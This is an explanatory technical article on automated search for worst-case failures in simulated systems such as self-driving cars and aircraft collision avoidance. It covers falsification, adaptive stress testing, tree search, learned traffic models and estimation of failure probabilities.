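# Automated search for worst-case failures in systems whose parts interact

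## What a worst-case search looks for and what must be fixed before it starts

Automated worst-case search is a group of methods for finding the conditions under which a system fails. An engineer supplies a simulator of the system and a list of the conditions that may vary. An algorithm then runs the simulator many times, using the results of earlier runs to look for conditions that lead to worse outcomes. Much of the literature concerns cars and aircraft, but the formulation is general. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, applies one framework to decision-making systems in fields from aviation to finance and healthcare.

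The methods matter most for systems with many interacting parts, because parts that each pass their own tests can still fail together. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, make this point about ships, whose propulsion, navigation and collision-avoidance systems often come from different suppliers. One such failure happened on the road in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power outage put out the traffic signals and many robotaxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, sent requests to the control center at the same moment to confirm how they should cross. A single request would have caused no trouble, but according to the company's explanation, reported in SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026), the requests overwhelmed the human staff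 and cars stalled in traffic.

### Why ordinary testing misses rare combinations

The simplest test of a car is to drive it and count accidents. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) calculated how much driving this would take. Human drivers have a fatal accident about once in a million hours, which at 30 miles per hour is 30 million miles. To show that a car is a thousand times safer, a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles, and start again whenever it changed the planning software. Even then, the car might avoid an accident by luck. If the probability of an accident is p per hour, the chance of driving 1/p hours without one is at least e⁻², or about 14 percent, and for small p it is nearer 37 percent. The three worked at Mobileye and were proposing their own formal model as the alternative, but the arithmetic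 does not depend on that.

Hand-written test scenes avoid the mileage, but there are too many combinations to test them all. A device with 20 settings of 10 values each has 10²⁰ combinations, which would take about three million years to try at a million tests a second. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) carried out studies of software failures between 1999 and 2004. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two conditions trigger most failures, progressively fewer failures need three or more, and nearly all need at most six. A tester can therefore cover every combination of up to six settings and skip the rest. But this rule comes from software with settings that take a handful of values, and a driving scene is a sequence. If another car may change its braking ten times a second, ten seconds of traffic contain a hundred separate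 settings.

A 2026 Waymo recall shows how few conditions need to combine to cause a failure. In April an empty robotaxi in San Antonio drove onto a flooded road with a 40 mph limit, and the water swept it into a creek. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), the cars could detect standing water on higher-speed roads and slow down without stopping. Tests on fast dry roads would never have exposed this problem, and tests with puddles on slow streets might also have missed it.

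Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, describe rarity and the number of variables as problems that make each other worse. More variables spread the data across a larger space, and rarity means that most of the data carry almost no information about the dangerous part of that space. In a 2022 preprint of the paper, Liu and Feng add that crashes alone are too narrow a target, because near misses also carry information. A search algorithm uses near misses to decide where to look next, so it needs a number that falls as a run gets closer to disaster.

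### Four things to fix first

Two cars are enough to show what a searcher has to decide. They drive in one lane at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), 30 metres apart. The leader brakes at a m/s², where a is 6 or more. The follower reacts after t seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². The leader covers 200/a metres before it stops; the follower covers 20t metres while reacting and 33.3 metres while braking. The final gap in metres is

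$$m(a,t) = 30 + \frac{200}{a} - 20t - 33.3$$

If both cars brake at 6 m/s² and the follower reacts in half a second, they stop 20 metres apart. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower takes 1.5 seconds to react, the formula gives −8.3 metres, so the cars crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the follower may also accelerate while reacting. Their proof explains why the final gap determines whether the cars crash. A leader that brakes harder than the follower is always the slower car, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

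**The system under test** is whatever the searcher is trying to make fail, here the following car. The searcher must choose what counts as part of it. Suppose an engineer treats the reaction time as a property of the car, fixed at 0.5 seconds. Then the follower crashes only if the leader brakes at more than 15 m/s², about one and a half times the acceleration of gravity, and the search will report that the car is safe. The search can find failures caused by reaction time only if that time is allowed to vary.

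**The disturbances** are everything the searcher may vary: here a and t, elsewhere a line outage, a price shock or an agent's instructions. The limits on them largely determine the result. If a may not exceed 8 and t may not exceed 1, the worst case leaves 1.7 metres between the cars, so no failure exists. Raising the limit on t to 1.5 makes a crash possible. Setting no limit on braking makes the result useless, because to survive unlimited braking a follower has to treat every car ahead as stationary, which in this example means keeping 43 metres away even with a half-second reaction. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that regulation should set such limits, since they amount to what one driver may assume about another.

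**The safety margin** is a number that is positive when a run is safe and negative when it fails. The falsification literature calls it robustness. Here, the margin is the final gap. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) uses the requirement that two aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The margin at each moment is then the larger of horizontal distance minus 500 and vertical distance minus 100, and the margin for the whole flight is the smallest of those values. Horizontal distances run to thousands of feet and vertical ones to hundreds, so the horizontal term can dominate the margin unless the engineer rescales the two terms.

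**The nominal distribution** is a model of how likely each disturbance is in ordinary operation. Experts can write it down, or an algorithm can learn it from data. For the two cars, a and t are independent and normally distributed, a with mean 6 and standard deviation 1, and t with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.25. The model has two flaws. It gives about 2 percent of drivers a negative reaction time, which does no harm because those runs are safe. It also allows the leader to brake more gently than 6, in which case the cars can be closest before they stop, but such runs account for well under 1 percent of the crashes.

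Other errors matter more. If the standard deviation of t is really 0.30, the probability of a crash triples. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* gives an example from a roundabout, where a simulator that gets the distances between circulating and entering cars slightly wrong can underestimate the crash rate and make an automated car look safer than it is.

### Three tasks and the questions they answer

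With these choices made, a searcher can ask three different things. Write x for a disturbance, m(x) for the safety margin of the run it produces and p(x) for its likelihood under the nominal distribution. In the definitions that Corso and colleagues give, put here in terms of the margin, the tasks are:

- Falsification: find any x with m(x) < 0.
- Most likely failure: among all x with m(x) < 0, find the one with the highest p(x).
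- Failure probability: find the total probability of all x with m(x) < 0.

Falsification tests whether a system can fail. One counterexample is enough, such as a = 8 with t = 1.5 for the two cars, and finding it requires no nominal distribution. However, the failure it finds may be extremely improbable. This crash combines braking 2 standard deviations above the mean with a reaction time 4 standard deviations above its mean.

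The most likely failure lies near a = 7.7 and t = 1.13, about 3.05 standard deviations from the mean, and is roughly 200 times as likely as the crash above. It combines moderately hard braking with a moderately slow reaction. To cause a crash with the other condition held at its mean, the reaction time would have to reach 1.5 seconds, 4 standard deviations out, or braking would have to reach 15 m/s², 9 standard deviations out. A tester who varies one condition at a time would therefore have to try much more extreme values before finding a crash.

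Searching for likely failures makes most sense where nobody can rule out failure. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that on any multi-lane road, a car surrounded by others cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it. A tester who finds such a crash learns little about the car's software, so likelihood helps separate the failures worth attention from the rest.

Failure probability is how often the system is expected to fail. Adding up the likelihood of every pair that leads to a crash gives about 0.001, or one crash in a thousand braking events of this kind. A thousand random simulations would have a 37 percent chance of showing no crashes. For much rarer failures, random simulation is impractical because it needs too many runs, so analysts deliberately sample dangerous cases and reweight the results.

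*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that estimating the failure probability can accomplish all three tasks. In the example, about 100 of 100,000 random draws of a and t will crash. Any of these crashes falsifies the claim of safety, the one with the highest likelihood approximates the most likely failure, and their share of the draws estimates the failure probability. Falsification alone does not accomplish the other two tasks. Its methods tend to settle on a single failure and leave the others unexplored, as *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out, and one crash does not show how many more there are.

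### Black-box and white-box search

A white-box method uses knowledge of how the system works inside. With the formula for the final gap, we can see that the gap shrinks whenever a or t rises, so the worst case within any limits is at the upper limit of both. A single calculation at a = 8 and t = 1 then proves that no crash is possible within those limits. Engineers call this kind of proof formal verification.

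A black-box method feeds disturbances into the system and observes the outcome. It would find the same crash at a = 8 and t = 1.5, but no finite number of safe runs would prove that the untested disturbances between them are safe. Corso and colleagues accept this limitation because proof methods must account for every possible execution and often do not scale to large systems. They also count a system as a black box if its code is available but the system is too complex to reason about. This is usually true of neural networks with millions of weights, though proofs are possible for small networks.

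Secrecy is another reason. In the ship simulations of Sitorus and colleagues, suppliers can deliver compiled models that hide their algorithms, so the searcher sees only inputs and outputs. A search can work with even less access. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* describes one that found failures of an aircraft collision-avoidance system by controlling only the seed of the simulator's random numbers. A manufacturer can therefore let an outside body test a product without revealing how it works. The article lists as an open question how sure anyone can be that a system is safe when such a search finds no failures.

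### Fixed environments and adaptive agents

All of this assumes that the same disturbance always has the same effect. Corso and colleagues explicitly assume that the system and its environment stay fixed, and that only the disturbances change what happens. A fixed environment can still include reactions, such as the follower braking when the leader brakes, as long as they follow the same rule in every run.

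An adaptive agent is a participant that changes its behavior in response to what others do, so it may follow a different rule next month than it does today. Suppose engineers cut the follower's average reaction time from 0.5 to 0.3 seconds. Every run gains 4 metres, and the failure probability drops from one in 1,000 to about one in 12,000. If human drivers then notice how promptly these cars brake and begin to pull in 4 metres closer in front of them, the gain disappears and the probability returns to one in 1,000. A search in the old simulator would miss this change because the simulator keeps the gap at 30 metres.

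Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make a related argument against simulators in general, concluding that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving itself. Even if a simulator is known to predict one driving program's accident rate, it may be wrong about a new program. The new program may, once in a hundred million times, do something odd that confuses the people around it, and the simulator may not reproduce that confusion because the old program never caused it. Their conclusion is too strong for narrow questions such as braking distance, but it is more convincing where the other participants are the main source of danger, as they often are in a market.

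### Which task suits whom

A designer with an unfinished product should start with falsification, because it needs no nominal distribution and each failure it finds is a concrete problem to fix. The designer should restart the search from different places to avoid finding the same crash repeatedly, and can search for the most likely failure once there are more faults than time to fix them.

A regulator deciding whether to approve a product usually needs the failure probability, because approval means comparing a risk with a threshold. The regulator should examine the nominal distribution as closely as the product, particularly if the manufacturer supplied it. In the two-car case, changing one standard deviation by 0.05 seconds tripled the estimated failure probability.

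A supervisor of banks or a power grid already in operation has few past disasters from which to estimate such a probability. Finding the most likely failure and checking whether it could really happen is often more useful than estimating the probability. The supervisor can also look for the worst outcome among disturbances no more extreme than a stated limit. For the two cars, with the limit at 3 standard deviations, the worst outcome is a gap of about 30 centimetres.

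## Finding a failing scenario in automated driving

To make a car's software fail, a designer must first express its safety rules as a number. The final gap was enough for the two braking cars, but most traffic rules also involve time. One rule might require a car to always keep its distance, and another might require it to clear a junction within ten seconds. Engineers write such rules in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about measurements that change over time, and calculate the safety margin from the written rule.

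### From a written rule to a safety margin

Take the rule "always keep two metres from other cars". At any single moment the margin is the gap minus 2. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) describes this number as roughly the distance by which the measurements could shift before the rule changed from satisfied to violated. A few operations then combine moments and rules:

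- "Always" takes the minimum over time, because one bad moment breaks the rule.
- "Eventually" takes the maximum over time, because one good moment satisfies it.
- "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" the larger.
- "Not" reverses the sign.

Suppose a simulator records gaps of 12, 7, 3.5, 2.6, 4, 6 and 9 metres at one-second intervals. Writing g(t) for the gap, the margin is

$$\min_t\,(g(t)-2) = 2.6-2 = 0.6$$

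A second rule requires the gap to return to five metres within two seconds whenever it falls below five. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so the margin at each moment is the largest gap from that moment to two seconds later, minus 5. At the third reading the gap is 3.5 metres and gets back to only 4 in the next two seconds, so the margin is −1. No other moment has a lower margin. Joining the two rules with "and" gives the smaller of their margins, 0.6 and −1, so the run fails even though the cars never came closer than 2.6 metres.

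Taking the minimum discards most of the run. A car that drops to 2.6 metres once and a car that stays there for ten seconds get the same margin, so a search treats them alike. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) compares several alternatives that use different minimum and maximum functions or measure each moment differently. The basic version is still the usual starting point. *Causality-Aided Falsification* (2017) credits it with starting research on falsification by optimization, and *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, scores runs with the same logic.

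### Random search and optimizers

Random search draws disturbances, runs the simulator and keeps the run with the lowest margin. Its chance of finding a crash depends heavily on how it draws the disturbances. If it draws the two cars' braking and reaction time from the nominal distribution, about one run in a thousand ends in a crash. If it draws them evenly from the allowed ranges, say 6 to 8 m/s² and 0 to 1.5 seconds, about 15 percent of runs do, and the first crash should turn up within about seven runs. Unlike the nominal rate, the 15 percent does not estimate how often cars crash.

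Random sampling rarely finds failures that require a long sequence of particular actions. Suppose a crash occurs only if the lead vehicle brakes hard for ten consecutive steps of a tenth of a second each, and each step has a one in ten chance of being hard braking. Then, on average, only one run in ten billion will produce the crash.

An evolutionary algorithm does better by using the margin. It keeps a population of disturbances, discards the safest ones and recombines the rest. For example, four runs of the two cars with braking (in m/s²) and reaction time (in seconds) of (6.5, 0.4), (7.5, 0.3), (6.2, 0.9) and (7.0, 0.6) end with gaps of about 19, 17, 11 and 13 metres. The algorithm keeps the last two and combines the braking of 7.0 from one with the reaction time of 0.9 from the other, which reduces the gap to about 7 metres. A random change then raises the reaction time to 1.2 seconds,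 which leaves just over a metre. Another raises the braking to 7.6 m/s², and the cars crash.

Simulated annealing works on one disturbance at a time. It makes a small random change and always accepts it if the margin falls. If the margin rises by Δ, it accepts the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that the algorithm gradually lowers. A change that adds 2 metres to the margin has a 37 percent chance of being accepted at T = 2 and about a 2 percent chance at T = 0.5. Accepting such changes early on lets the search move away from a disturbance that doesn't cause a crash but that any small change would make safer.

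S-TaLiRo, one of the first falsification tools, used simulated annealing to minimize the margin by which a run satisfied a temporal-logic requirement. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) points out that such optimizers don't use the order of events. An optimizer given a hundred braking values changes some of them and reruns the entire scene. If the first two seconds of an earlier run put the cars in a dangerous position, the optimizer can't return to that point and try different endings.

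### Tree search and reinforcement learning

Monte Carlo tree search does go back. It builds a tree in which each node is a situation in the simulator and each branch is a disturbance applied there. In every round the algorithm follows branches from the start, adds one new situation, finishes the run with random disturbances, and then updates the average reward of each branch it used. At a situation s, it picks the disturbance x with the highest value of

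$$Q(s,x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,x)}}$$

Here Q is the estimated reward from choosing x, N(s) is the number of visits to the situation, N(s,x) is the number of times the algorithm has tried x there, and c sets how much the algorithm explores. With c = 100, the value Lee and colleagues used, a disturbance tried 4 times in 100 visits gets a bonus of 107, and one tried 25 times gets 43. The algorithm therefore retries rarely chosen disturbances even if their first results were poor.

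In the best case, each tenth of a second of hard braking visibly narrows the final gap. The tree search can then settle the ten steps one at a time, with roughly ten trials each, so it needs about a hundred runs instead of ten billion. If the gap stays the same until all ten steps of hard braking are in place, the tree search is no better than random search.

A tree search covers a single starting situation and has to start again for each new scene. Reinforcement learning, a family of methods that learn from rewards, can instead train a policy, usually a neural network, that immediately produces a disturbance for any situation. The algorithm runs the policy many times and adjusts the network so that disturbances followed by high rewards become more likely. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes this training as needing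 millions of rounds and complicated rewards. The paper argues for using language models instead, but few people who have trained such policies would dispute that the training is demanding.

### Adaptive stress testing

An optimizer that only lowers the margin finds the most extreme crash the limits allow, which here is the improbable one at 8 m/s² and 1.5 seconds. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead.

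Lee and colleagues set the problem up as a Markov decision process, a standard model of choices made one after another. The state is everything in the simulator at a given moment, including the internal state of the system under test. The action is the disturbance that the searcher applies. The simulator then advances one step, the system under test reacts, and the searcher receives a reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without failure} \\ \log p(x\mid s) & \text{at every earlier step}\end{cases}$$

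R_E is a fixed bonus of zero or more, d is the miss distance (such as the closest approach of two aircraft), and p(x|s) is the likelihood of disturbance x in situation s. The algorithm maximizes the sum over the run. Adding the logarithms of the likelihoods gives the logarithm of their product, so the last line favors sequences that are likely as a whole.

The size of the bonus matters, as the two cars show. The table gives log-likelihoods relative to the most ordinary run.

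| Run | Braking (m/s²) | Reaction (s) | Log-likelihood | Final gap (m) | Total, R_E = 0 | Total, R_E = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 | 0.5 | 0 | 20 | −20 | −20 |
| Near miss | 7.5 | 1.0 | −3.1 | 3.4 | −6.5 | −6.5 |
| Improbable crash | 8 | 1.5 | −10 | crash | −10 | 90 |
| Likely crash | 7.7 | 1.14 | −4.7 | crash | −4.7 | 95.3 |

Without a bonus, the near miss scores higher than the improbable crash, so a search that had found only those two would return a safe run as its best result. With a bonus of 100, both crashes score above both safe runs, and the likelier crash scores highest. The reward doesn't depend on how severe a crash is, so once the search has found a crash, it spends all further effort looking for a likelier one.

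Lee and colleagues tested aircraft software that came as a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so the search could not read or save a situation. Instead, it chose the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the algorithm can return to an earlier situation by resetting the simulator and replaying the seeds that led there. At each step, the simulator reports the likelihood of what happened, whether a failure occurred and the miss distance.

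Neighboring seeds produce unrelated maneuvers, so the search cannot try the same maneuver slightly harder. There are also so many seeds that a naive tree search would try a new one on every visit and never identify which ones work. The algorithm therefore adds a new seed at a situation only while the number already tried there is below 0.5 × N^0.85, where N is the number of visits to that situation. After 100 visits, that allows about 25 seeds.

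### The aircraft study

The system under test was a prototype of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace TCAS, the collision-avoidance system then in use. Such systems detect nearby aircraft and issue instructions to pilots to climb or descend. In each simulated encounter, every aircraft carried the same software.

For encounters between two aircraft, a statistical model built from US radar data supplied starting positions likely to lead to conflict and the likelihood of each pilot maneuver. The search controlled how the pilots flew until the software gave an instruction. The pilots then obeyed its vertical commands perfectly, five seconds after a first instruction and three seconds after later ones. The sensors had no noise. Each encounter lasted at most 50 one-second steps, and the search ran 2,000 simulations for each encounter.

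The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 encounters. In a second experiment, with three aircraft heading for the same point and 1,000 simulations per encounter, it found near mid-air collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. Lee and colleagues also ran random simulations of two-aircraft encounters on the same laptop for the same computing time and found no near mid-air collisions.

The 18 percent measures how often the search succeeded, not how often aircraft would nearly collide. In almost six million random encounters from the same traffic model, a later prototype had a near collision in about one of every 5,700. If the search finds no near collision in an encounter, one may still be possible.

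Most of the near collisions had several causes. In one, the aircraft were turning towards each other and crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded. The instruction to climb was sensible when the software issued it, but by the time the pilot obeyed, that aircraft was below the other.

The most useful finding came from the three-aircraft encounters. The software coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs and the other descends. With three aircraft, one can receive conflicting messages from the other two, and it normally stays level while they move around it. The search found cases in which all three received conflicting messages, got the same vertical instruction, and converged without gaining any vertical separation. The development team already knew of the problem and was working on it. Tests of single parts miss this kind of failure because the coordination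 rule works for any two aircraft.

The prototype in that study is long out of date, and researchers have since applied the method to cars, electric ferries and planners built on language models. Li, Deng and Sun (2026), in *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search*, applied tree search to simulated streets in four accident-prone parts of Hong Kong. The search controls one vehicle, and all the others follow a standard driver model in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. Its reward combines a bonus for crashes unlike earlier ones with penalties for harsh acceleration, sharp turns and other unnatural driving.

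In 2,000 runs, the search caused a collision 85 percent of the time with the penalties and 75.6 percent without them, although one would expect the penalties to make crashes harder to find. It also found more distinct collisions per run with the penalties, about 428 against 381. This may be because the penalties concentrated the search on hard braking, whereas without them it spread its attempts over every kind of dangerous maneuver. The 85 percent figure measures how easily a hostile vehicle can crash into SUMO's default drivers. Li and colleagues did not put an automated driving system in the other vehicles, so the figure is little evidence of how such a system would perform.

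### Learned traffic models

According to Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, the popular simulators either move other vehicles by simple rules, as SUMO does, or replay recorded trajectories, and neither method reproduces the range of real driving. In a replay, the car behind does not react when the tested car brakes. A learned traffic model is trained on recordings of human driving and generates behavior that responds to what happens in the simulation.

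Diffusion models are one way to generate plausible traffic. During training, engineers add random noise to recorded trajectories, and a neural network learns to remove it. To generate new traffic, the network starts from pure noise and removes it over many small steps until plausible trajectories remain. To steer the result towards a collision, the searcher adds a small push at every step in the direction that lowers the safety margin. The push has to be strong enough to produce more than ordinary traffic, but not so strong that cars swerve into each other for no reason.

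The push requires a gradient, which measures how the margin would change if each trajectory moved slightly. The tested car's software rarely provides one. The searcher can substitute a simple prediction of where the car will go, but must then run the real software in the finished scene to see whether the car crashes. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes LD-Scene, which combines a diffusion model with instructions from a language model to generate dangerous scenes. It also mentions Versatile Behavior Diffusion and SceneDiffuser++, and notes that learned simulators of this kind aim to produce realistic traffic in general rather than to expose the weaknesses of one driving system.

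Closed-loop adversarial training also uses the crashes to improve the driving software. A generator produces scenes in which the software does badly, engineers retrain the software on those scenes, and the generator then trains against the improved version. Do and colleagues explain why this often goes wrong when a collision is the only signal. The generator may settle on one type of crash. It also can't learn much from the signal if almost every scene ends in a crash because the driving software is still poor, or if almost none does because the generator is poor. Because both the software and the generator keep changing, a scene that caused a crash in one round may not cause one in the next.

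SPHINX adds information about why the software failed. It records which parts of the camera image influenced the steering, how uncertain the controls were and how abruptly they changed. A model that handles both images and text uses this record to diagnose the failure, for example that the car detected an oncoming vehicle but reacted too late. A language model then writes a scene that causes the same mistake, and engineers add the scene to the training data.

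Do and colleagues tested four driving programs on five kinds of dangerous scene, such as sudden braking and cars pulling out from the roadside. The average share of scenes the programs completed without a violation rose from 30 percent to 90 percent after retraining with SPHINX, compared with 65 percent after retraining with LLM-Attacker and 50 percent with ChatScene, two rival generators. However, the test scenes came from the three generators being compared, so each method was tested partly on its own kind of scene. A fairer test would use dangerous scenes from an independent source. The description is also careless in places, listing a program called MILE in the setup but one called TCP in the results.

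### Language models that propose scenarios

The optimizers described so far can only vary what an engineer has listed. For example, if nobody listed a parked bus that hides a pedestrian, changing the braking values will not produce one. A language model can suggest adding the bus because its training text includes descriptions of parked buses.

ChatScene (2024) turns a written description into a program for the driving simulator CARLA by assembling ready-made pieces of code. Later systems also use simulation results to guide the next scene. In the design by Hodge and colleagues, a language model that runs on a laptop writes a scene with obstacles, waypoints and goals, and a second model critiques it. After the simulation, the scores determine whether the next scene should resemble this one or differ from it.

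Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* that the text of a scene can be plausible and still describe movements no vehicle could make. They reviewed 31 studies and found no standard measure of scenario quality, which makes it hard to compare claims about rival systems.

Gu, Koufos and colleagues (2026) compared versions of the same system in *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems*. They divided the tester into cooperating programs called agents. A fuzzer uses a language model to write traffic scenes and simulates fog, rain or darkness by adding errors to the tested car's estimates of position and speed. Each scene runs once with the errors and once without, and a validator compares the two runs. An orchestrator reads the results from a shared record and chooses which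 scenes to develop further.

Failures per 100 scenarios were as follows:

| Road | All agents, with shared record | Fuzzer and validator, no shared record | Fuzzer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 52 | 14 | 12 |
| Roundabout | 52 | 58 | 38 |

Coordination made a large difference on the highway but none, or a slightly negative one, on the roundabout. Each version ran for 50 iterations per road, and if an iteration is one scenario, 52% against 58% means 26 failures against 29, which could easily be chance. The rise from 38% to 58% is odd, because without the shared record the validator apparently had no influence on which scenes the fuzzer wrote. Chance may account for some of the rise, or the validator may simply have flagged more failures. The results may differ between the roads because dense roundabout traffic produces failures without much guidance, so a search has less to add.

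A failure here can be a collision, a near miss, a lane departure, speeding or a perception fault. The coordinated version found many more failures than the uncoordinated one, but on the highway both found the same number of types by this coarse count, an average of 3.9 of the five. The tested car followed simple fixed rules in a lightweight simulator, and Gu and colleagues say that its crashes should not be read as those of a real driving system.

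### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | A simulator and limits on the disturbances | First, and as a baseline for everything else |
| Evolutionary algorithm or annealing | A margin that changes gradually | Scenes described by a short list of settings |
| Tree search | A simulator that can return to or replay earlier situations | Long sequences from one starting scene, including with hidden software |
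| Reinforcement learning | Very many cheap runs and a carefully designed reward | Many starting scenes, or repeated tests of similar software |
| Adaptive stress testing | Tree search or reinforcement learning, plus a nominal distribution | Crashes are easy to find and their likelihood matters |
| Diffusion model | A large collection of recorded driving | The result depends on how other drivers react |
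| Language model | A written description of the setting and a check on physics | Engineers suspect that their list of disturbances is incomplete |

When a single run takes hours, Bayesian optimization is usually the better choice. It picks each run using a fast statistical approximation of the simulator. The methods also work well together. For example, a language model can propose the parked bus, and an evolutionary algorithm can then find the speed and timing at which the car hits the pedestrian. A language model is wasteful for small numerical adjustments, such as changing a braking value from 7.0 to 7.6.

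### Crashes the car could not avoid

In its slides, Toyota Research Institute of North America points out that "never crash" is an inadequate rule and asks what exceptions it should have. Without exceptions, the search results include many crashes that no driver could have prevented.

Temporal logic can express the exception. Suppose another car cuts in at the same speed of 20 metres per second and immediately brakes at 6 m/s², and the tested car brakes equally hard once it reacts. Even with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, the tested car covers 4 metres before it brakes, so it cannot avoid hitting a car that cuts in closer than that. The rule becomes "do not crash, or the other car cut in less than 4 metres ahead", and its margin is the larger of the margins of its two parts. If the tested car takes half a second to react and the other car cuts in at 3 metres, the final gap is −7 metres,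 but the exception's margin is 1, so the run does not count as a failure. If the other car cuts in at 8 metres instead, the gap is −2 and the exception's margin is −4, so the rule's margin is −2 and the tested car is at fault.

Writing such exceptions for every kind of crash takes a lot of work. SPHINX instead uses a general filter that rejects scenes where other vehicles break traffic rules or where the collision would happen whatever the tested car did. Someone must still decide which collisions a competent driver could have avoided.

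Comparing two systems avoids some of that judgment. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side with the same seeds and rewarded the search for finding near collisions that happened with only one of them. If the other system avoided the near collision, it was probably avoidable. This isn't proof, because once the two systems give different instructions, the same seed can produce different pilot behavior. From 2,700 starting encounters, the search found 28 runs in which only ACAS X failed and, with the roles reversed, 39 in which only TCAS failed.

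### Many copies of one crash

Those 28 runs came from just 10 starting encounters, so there were far fewer distinct problems than failures. This is common, because once a search has found a crash, small variations on it are the easiest way to earn more reward. A designer can end up with hundreds of reports of the same fault.

Li and colleagues counter this with their bonus for new crashes, and Gu and colleagues with an orchestrator that rewards novelty. Both methods need a definition of "different", and the obvious definitions are unreliable. Two crashes of the braking cars, at (8, 1.5) and (7.6, 1.2), are more than a standard deviation apart in reaction time, yet both come from a slow reaction to hard braking, and one repair would fix both. Conversely, Do and colleagues observe that two collisions can look alike from outside when one comes from noticing the other car too late and the other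 from unstable steering.

Lee and colleagues sorted their near collisions by hand, which is feasible for 18 but not for 428 per run. A practical test for larger numbers is to fix one crash and rerun the others. Those that disappear had the same cause, at least as far as that repair is concerned. This takes simulator time, but it measures how many repairs remain, which is what the designer cares about.

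### Rewards that favor absurd behavior

A search maximizes the reward as written, even if that reward encourages the wrong behavior. Suppose an engineer wants to encourage close encounters and gives the hostile car 1 point for each step within five metres of the tested car and 20 points for a crash, which ends the run. A crash at step 10 earns at most 30 points. Tailgating for all 50 steps earns 50 points without a crash and up to 70 with a crash at the end, so the search learns to delay the crash as long as possible. Adaptive stress testing avoids this problem by counting the miss distance only once, at the end of the run.

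Flaws in the simulator cause similar problems. If two vehicles can start in the same place, a search will produce such a scene, because an overlap at the first step is the easiest collision to find. Before accepting a scene, SPHINX checks for these overlaps, sudden jumps in position, and corners taken faster than the tires allow.

Penalties for unnatural driving, like those of Li and colleagues, or a realism score applied afterwards can remove many of the remaining unrealistic scenarios. A likelihood term removes others, but only to the extent that the nominal distribution is accurate. In the aircraft study, some near collisions happened because a pilot flying level suddenly climbed or dived towards another aircraft that was about to pass. Lee and colleagues judged these cases to be even rarer than their model implied, because real pilots receive a warning about nearby traffic well before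 the first instruction, which the simulator omitted.

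## Estimating how often failures would occur

Neither the share of a search's runs that fail nor the likelihood of the most likely failure shows how often failures would occur in ordinary operation. For example, two systems might each have ten independent disturbances, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. System A fails when its first disturbance exceeds 4. System B fails when the square root of the sum of all ten squares exceeds 4. In both, the most likely failure lies 4 standard deviations from the mean and has the same likelihood. Yet A fails in about 3 of 100,000 runs and B in about 1 of 10, because any combination of disturbances can make B fail if it is large enough.

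### The cost of plain sampling

The direct way to measure a failure probability P is to draw disturbances from the nominal distribution, run the simulator n times and report the share of runs that fail. Each run counts as 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't, so it has mean P and variance P(1 − P). The average of n independent runs then has a standard deviation of √(P(1 − P)/n). Dividing by P gives the relative error r, and solving for n gives the number of runs:

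$$r=\sqrt{\frac{1-P}{nP}},\qquad n=\frac{1-P}{r^2P}\approx\frac{1}{r^2P}$$

Estimating P with a relative error of 10 percent, which puts the 95 percent confidence interval at roughly 20 percent either side of the estimate, takes about 100/P runs. That is enough runs to produce about 100 failures, however rare they are. For the two braking cars, it means 100,000 runs, which would take 69 days at one minute per run. At the same speed, a crash that happens once in ten million runs would take 1,900 years to estimate this precisely.

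### What a clean record proves

Often the tester sees no failures at all. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − P)ⁿ, or about e^(−nP) when P is small. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the largest P that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

$$e^{-nP}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad P=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After a thousand runs without a failure, a tester can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that P is below 0.003. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) calculate a rate of one fatal crash per 99 million miles from US figures for 2013. This is lower than the rate in the rougher calculation by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. To show that its cars have fatal crashes no more often, a company would need to drive them about 300 million miles without one.

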